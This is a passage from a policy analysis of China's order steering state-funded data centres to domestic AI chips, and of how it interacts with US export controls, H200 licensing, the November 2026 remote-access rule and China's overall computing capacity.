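The order can explain very little of the collapse in Nvidia's approved sales, which happened before Reuters reported the order. Kress told investors that large purchase orders "never materialized" in the quarter that ended in October 2025, according to Motley Fool's *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript, November 19, 2025 (NVDA)* (2025). She blamed geopolitical issues and growing competition in China. Regulators had reportedly begun giving the order some weeks before 5 November, so it may have affected sales at the end of that quarter. It cannot account for the lack of sales from May to July.

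IDC's figures are more consistent with the order having reduced purchases. Nvidia shipped 678,000 cards in the first half of 2026, down 44% from a year earlier, which implies about 1.21 million in the first half of 2025. It shipped 2.2 million in all of 2025, so about 990,000 were in the second half. Half-year shipments therefore fell by about 220,000 cards before the order and by about 310,000 after it.

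For Huawei, by contrast, the same subtraction gives about 308,000 cards in the first half of 2025, 504,000 in the second half and 572,000 in the first half of 2026. Most of this growth came before the order could have had much effect, since data centres usually buy servers months before they arrive. Cambricon's boom started even earlier, with revenue rising about 44-fold in the first half of 2025, to $402.7 million (Fortune, 2025). The half-year card estimates would be wrong if IDC changed its definitions between reports.

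The order may still have raised demand even though Huawei's growth slowed in 2026. If Huawei was already selling every chip it could make, new state-funded customers would have lengthened its waiting list without raising its shipments. They might also have turned to smaller suppliers, which would fit the jump in the last row of the table.

US export controls, the Chinese notices about the H20 and the electricity subsidies all affected the same buyers in the same months. China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China’s AI Chip Market, Nvidia’s Share Falls* (2026) reports that Beijing also required Chinese companies to get approval before importing even the chips that Washington allowed. A state-funded developer that switched to Huawei in early 2026 could have done so for any of these reasons.

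Private companies still wanted Nvidia's products. In October 2026, Reuters reported that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's new RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China Firms Order $35 Billion in Nvidia Chips, Reuters Says* (2026). That was more cards than all suppliers together shipped in China in the first half of the year. The order had a total list price of more than $35 billion, or about $12,000 per card.

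Nvidia has not yet sold those cards. It told customers that it could not guarantee delivery, and buyers who expect a shortage sometimes ask for more than they need. It is also unclear whether a state-funded project could use the RTX Pro 5500, which is a workstation card, because Reuters's sources on the order mentioned only the H20, H200 and B200. ByteDance's attempt to buy the cards is odd if regulators had barred it from using Nvidia chips in new data centres, but it may have wanted them for other sites, or the instruction may not have covered them. Demand on this scale makes it unlikely that Nvidia's decline came mainly from Chinese companies losing interest in its products.

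To isolate the order's effect, researchers would need to know which chips each project bought, how it was funded and how far its construction had progressed by autumn 2025. They could then compare state-funded projects with private ones. Suppose Nvidia's share of new chips fell from 50% to 10% in state-funded projects and from 50% to 35% in private ones. US controls and import approvals affected both groups, so they could explain a fall of about 15 percentage points in each. The order might explain the other 25 points in state-funded projects.

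That comparison would still be imperfect, because Beijing also pressured private buyers, and state-funded buyers may have had less money or different needs. A better test would compare state-funded projects that were 20% to 30% complete when the order arrived with those that were 30% to 40% complete. The two groups should have been similar in most other ways, but the order reportedly required only the less finished projects to remove their foreign chips. If Nvidia chip use then fell much further in those projects, the order would be the most likely reason.

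## How have the order and US export controls affected each other?

Once the order applied, an Nvidia chip could legally enter a new state-funded data centre in China only if the US government let Nvidia sell that chip and the Chinese government let the data centre buy it.

| Chip | Date | Washington: export | Beijing: purchase by a state-funded project | Beijing: purchase by a private company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
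| H20 | November 2025 | Yes, with a licence | No | Discouraged |
| H20 | December 2026 | Yes, with a licence | Unknown | Only with import approval |
| H200 | November 2025 | No | No | Unknown |
| H200 | Late January 2026 | Case by case | Unknown | Yes, for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent |
| H200 | December 2026 | Case by case, but Nvidia had stopped shipping | Unknown | Only with import approval |
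| B200 | November 2025 | No | No | Unknown |
| B200 | December 2026 | No | Unknown | Unknown |

The November 2025 entries for state-funded projects are based on Reuters's two sources. The later entries are unknown because Beijing is not known to have confirmed, changed or withdrawn the order.

### The H200 in 2026

On 8 December 2025, about a month after Reuters reported the order, Trump announced on social media that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China. The US government would take 25% of the proceeds, and Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained off limits. The Bureau of Industry and Security put this into effect on 13 January 2026. It had previously refused such licences by default but would now review each application case by case, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026).

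The licences required exporters to show that sales to China would not leave American customers short, and required Chinese buyers to adopt procedures to keep the chips within US rules, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian summary of a South China Morning Post article. The chips also had to be tested independently in the United States, which is unlikely to have reassured Chinese officials, who had accused Nvidia of back doors six months earlier.

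The Institute for Progress (2026), a Washington think tank, estimated that the rule could permit exports of up to one million chips. That would give Chinese AI companies about four times the computing power that China's own factories could supply in 2026. Later in January, Reuters reported that Beijing had approved purchases of more than 400,000 H200s by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent.

Nvidia delivered far fewer chips. Its sales of H200s and other Hopper chips to China over two quarters totalled less than $3.3 billion, or fewer than 165,000 chips if each cost $20,000. Guidance from Beijing had reportedly stalled licensed deals by May, and Nvidia stopped shipping in November.

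The order probably did not influence Trump's decision. His announcement did not mention it, and although officials may have discussed it privately, they already had a reason to allow sales. Bessent and Lutnick had argued in the summer of 2025 that selling the H20 would hold back Huawei's growth, and the same reasoning applied to a better chip.

### The November 2026 rules

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could avoid both governments' restrictions by renting Nvidia chips in another country. The order covered only data centres in China, and the 2023 US rules did not restrict remote access. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricted it from 19 November.

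Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to an overseas data centre if the supplier knows the centre will provide "significant" computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. The Bureau reviews applications case by case. Data centres that already had such customers must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, to keep serving them. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what people see in online shops and on social media.

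Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, gives the threshold as a total processing performance of 12 million. A chip's score is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,840. Roughly 758 H100s therefore reach the threshold, which press reports round to 750.

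A training run that takes ten thousand such chips about a month would take 750 of them more than a year. The threshold also applies to the combined total of data centres that work together as one system. A Chinese company may still be able to rent smaller amounts from several unconnected sites, but that would be of little use for training one large model, which needs fast links between chips.

The Bureau now also requires licences to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk that buyers will divert them. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the sale.

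Another part of the rule affects the domestic chips that the order told state-funded projects to buy. Some Chinese companies design AI chips and pay foreign factories, such as TSMC in Taiwan, to make them. Under US rules, a factory must presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless the designer has approved status or someone shows that it isn't. The new rule gives Chinese designers fewer ways to overcome that presumption. Reuters reported in November that TSMC had suspended some advanced orders from Chinese designers and was generally steering these companies towards 28- and 40-nanometre processes, which date from around 2010. Huawei is less exposed to the rule because it already relies mainly on SMIC.

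State-funded projects that follow the order have to buy from suppliers whose output Washington is limiting. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), whose title uses the Trump administration's name for AI, says the rule was meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. That stated reason is unrelated to the order.

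Politics that month help explain the timing. Huang had resigned the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company under US criminal investigation over Nvidia chips that may have gone to China. Trump suggested that Lutnick might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to the Associated Press report *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (ABC News, 2026). Beijing called the new rule "economic coercion".

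### How much Chinese AI runs on rented and smuggled chips

The Institute for Progress estimated in October 2026 that Chinese AI companies got about 24% of their computing power by renting chips in overseas data centres and about 22% from smuggled chips, according to a Korean news report (정, 2026, *中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상*).

To reach its total, the institute added up chips made in China, legal imports, smuggled chips and overseas cloud services, converting each into the number of H100s with the same total arithmetic speed. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which uses the same approach, warns that arithmetic speed leaves out memory and software, which also affect a chip's usefulness. The method therefore probably overstates the usefulness of Chinese chips, since their software gives developers more trouble.

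The institute put the total at 4.6 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2026. If the trend before the November rule had continued, the total would have reached 8.8 million a year later, and rented computing power would have grown from about 1 million to 2.8 million, almost a third of the total. The H200s that Nvidia sold legally in 2026 would be less than 4% of the 2026 total.

The smuggling figure is the least certain, because smugglers try not to leave records. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents had entered China illegally by the end of 2025. Its median estimate was 660,000, or about a third of China's computing power. The Institute for Progress's 22% would be roughly a million by the end of 2026, which is within Epoch AI's range. Trade records also suggest that the flow is large. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics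 of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

Some coverage added the 24% and the 22% and described the total as China's dependence on Nvidia. Actual dependence is probably higher, because the total excludes Nvidia chips that China imported legally. ServerNews reported that the institute expected US-designed chips to provide about 65% of Chinese computing power in 2027.

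The order could not directly affect the rented share, since those chips are outside China. But it may have increased that share indirectly, if developers who could not find Nvidia chips in China's state-funded centres rented them in Malaysia instead. There is no data on how many did.

### The 2027 budgets

Within two weeks of the November rule, three of China's largest internet companies were moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to Chinese suppliers, according to four people familiar with the matter cited by Reuters in *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance to shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). Tencent was considering moving as much as half of its planned spending on buying and renting Nvidia chips and related hardware. One source said Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan (about $4.5 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2027.

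Much of the money would go to chips from companies that the buyers own or back. Alibaba planned to spend more on T-Head, its chip unit, and Tencent might buy more from Enflame, in which it has invested. ByteDance planned to spend more on chips it designs itself while still buying from Huawei and Cambricon.

The sources said domestic factories could not keep up with demand, so the companies may not be able to spend all of this money. Three of the sources expected total AI investment by Chinese cloud providers to slow. The companies were waiting to see how strictly Washington would enforce the rule before settling the amounts.

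These are private companies that had ordered more than 3 million Nvidia graphics cards as recently as October. They were still interested in Nvidia after a year of Chinese restrictions, but the sources said Washington's new rule was now pushing them towards domestic suppliers.

### Did export controls create the demand for domestic chips?

Huang has long argued that tighter controls speed up China's move to its own chips and waste a chance to keep it dependent on American ones. On this view, the controls pushed Nvidia's Chinese customers to Huawei. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* similarly argues that Chinese companies cut off from the best chips had to find workarounds. The 2027 budgets are good evidence for this argument, since US restrictions directly caused the change.

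Defenders of the controls reply that Beijing wanted self-reliance anyway. China set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the first broad US controls on AI chips. In April 2026, Kyle Chan testified to the House select committee on China that the country was "aggressively pursuing semiconductor self-sufficiency".

The order's timing and scope fit the defenders' argument better than Huang's. It came to light about a week after Trump and Xi met, during a trade truce, and regulators had been giving instructions for some weeks before that. It also covered the H20, which Washington had allowed Nvidia to sell since the summer. If China used domestic chips only because it could not buy American ones, it would have had no reason to ban the H20.

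Earlier US controls could still have caused the order, because Washington's reversals on the H20 had given Beijing reason to fear another cut-off. The truce makes it less likely that Beijing was retaliating for a new US measure, but it is weaker evidence against the view that three years of controls had made Beijing wary.

The H200 approvals complicate both arguments. An H200 has almost seven times the computing power of an H20, and when Washington offered it, Beijing let three private companies buy more than 400,000. Beijing was evidently willing to depend somewhat on American chips when they were good enough, which supports Huang's case for selling better ones. But it limited the purchases, and its guidance reportedly stalled them within months.

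Defenders of the controls also argue that restrictions on chipmaking tools keep China's domestic chips scarce, no matter how many customers Huawei has. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* points to lithography machines, almost all of which come from the Dutch company ASML.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumes that Huawei would make 800,000 AI chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. These figures are generous, as IDC counted only 572,000 shipped in China in the first half of 2026. Even so, Huawei would produce about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027, because Nvidia's output would grow much faster.

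Other estimates are similar. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and about 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 1% to 2% as much as the United States in 2026.

These figures are strong evidence against the claim that export controls are quickly creating an equal to Nvidia. They are weaker evidence against the claim that the controls gave Huawei its customers in China, because a supplier can take over much of its home market while remaining tiny by world standards. Controls on chips send Chinese buyers to Huawei, while controls on chipmaking tools limit how many of them it can serve.

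### The computing gap

Whether the order widens the American lead in computing power depends on who buys the chips that state-funded projects give up. Suppose American companies have 60 units of computing power and Chinese companies expect to have 10, including 2 units of Nvidia chips for state-funded centres. If private Chinese companies buy those chips instead, the American lead stays at 6 to 1. It rises to 7.5 to 1 if nobody in either country buys them, and to 7.75 to 1 if American companies do.

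The first case is most likely for grey-market chips already in China, because private demand is strong. The licensed H200s fit the other two cases better, because Beijing's guidance also held up sales to private companies. The lost computing power could be large. According to *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, H200 exports at the full limit would raise China's total computing power by more than 250% over its projected level for 2026.

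Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) models US policy up to 2030. It compares the computing power installed in the United States with all the computing power available to Chinese firms, including what they rent abroad. If the United States strictly enforced its limits on remote access and smuggling and withdrew the H200 licences, its lead in 2027 would be 12 to 1 instead of 6 to 1. By 2030, the lead would be 17 to 1 if Chinese chip production grew slowly, but only 5 to 1 if it grew quickly. In the other scenario, a US deal lets Chinese companies rent chips through large American cloud providers, and the lead falls from 7 to 1 in 2027 to between 3 to 1 and 5 to 1 in 2030.

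The model does not include the order, but it helps explain why Beijing might accept a loss now. If the US enforces its controls strictly, the 2030 ratio varies more than threefold depending on how much Chinese factories grow. The order helps only if guaranteed customers make those factories grow faster. Chinese suppliers already had more demand than they could meet in 2026. Extra purchases do not provide lithography machines or memory, but they do give suppliers revenue to invest and engineers a reason to fix the software.

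The size of the US lead matters most to people who think AI will soon be able to build better AI. According to Rhodium Group, Anthropic and other supporters of strict controls argue that the United States has a limited time to use its advantage. But computing power is an imperfect guide to the quality of a country's models. The Institute for Progress estimated that the United States had about 16 times as much computing power for training as China, yet the best Chinese models were only about six and a half months behind, ServerNews reported. The institute attributed the small gap between models partly to distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

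### US leverage

Washington's leverage over Chinese AI companies depends on how much they need what it can withhold. The order was meant to reduce that need, and it probably did in state-funded projects that complied. New US restrictions would affect a developer much less once it has moved its code from CUDA to Huawei's platform.

China's leading private companies remained exposed to US export controls, especially through the chips they rented abroad. In May 2026 the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington research institute, suggested that the US government might have left such rentals open to them on purpose, because the rentals let it see what Chinese companies were doing, earned money for American cloud providers and preserved leverage for later.

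The US government used that leverage in November, and it worked quickly. Reuters reported delays at two Chinese AI start-ups: Z.ai fell behind schedule on its next flagship model, and Moonshot AI warned that the time between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to the Associated Press's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026).

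Lau also said that Chinese companies would all have to rely on domestic chips in the longer run. If they do, Washington will have less leverage over them in future. It could keep some by granting licences to data centres that serve Chinese customers, since it could later revoke the licences. Chinese companies may also be able to rent chips in American data centres. The Carnegie Endowment pointed out that sales of chips to companies operating in the United States are not exports, which leaves the Bureau with few ways to stop such rentals.
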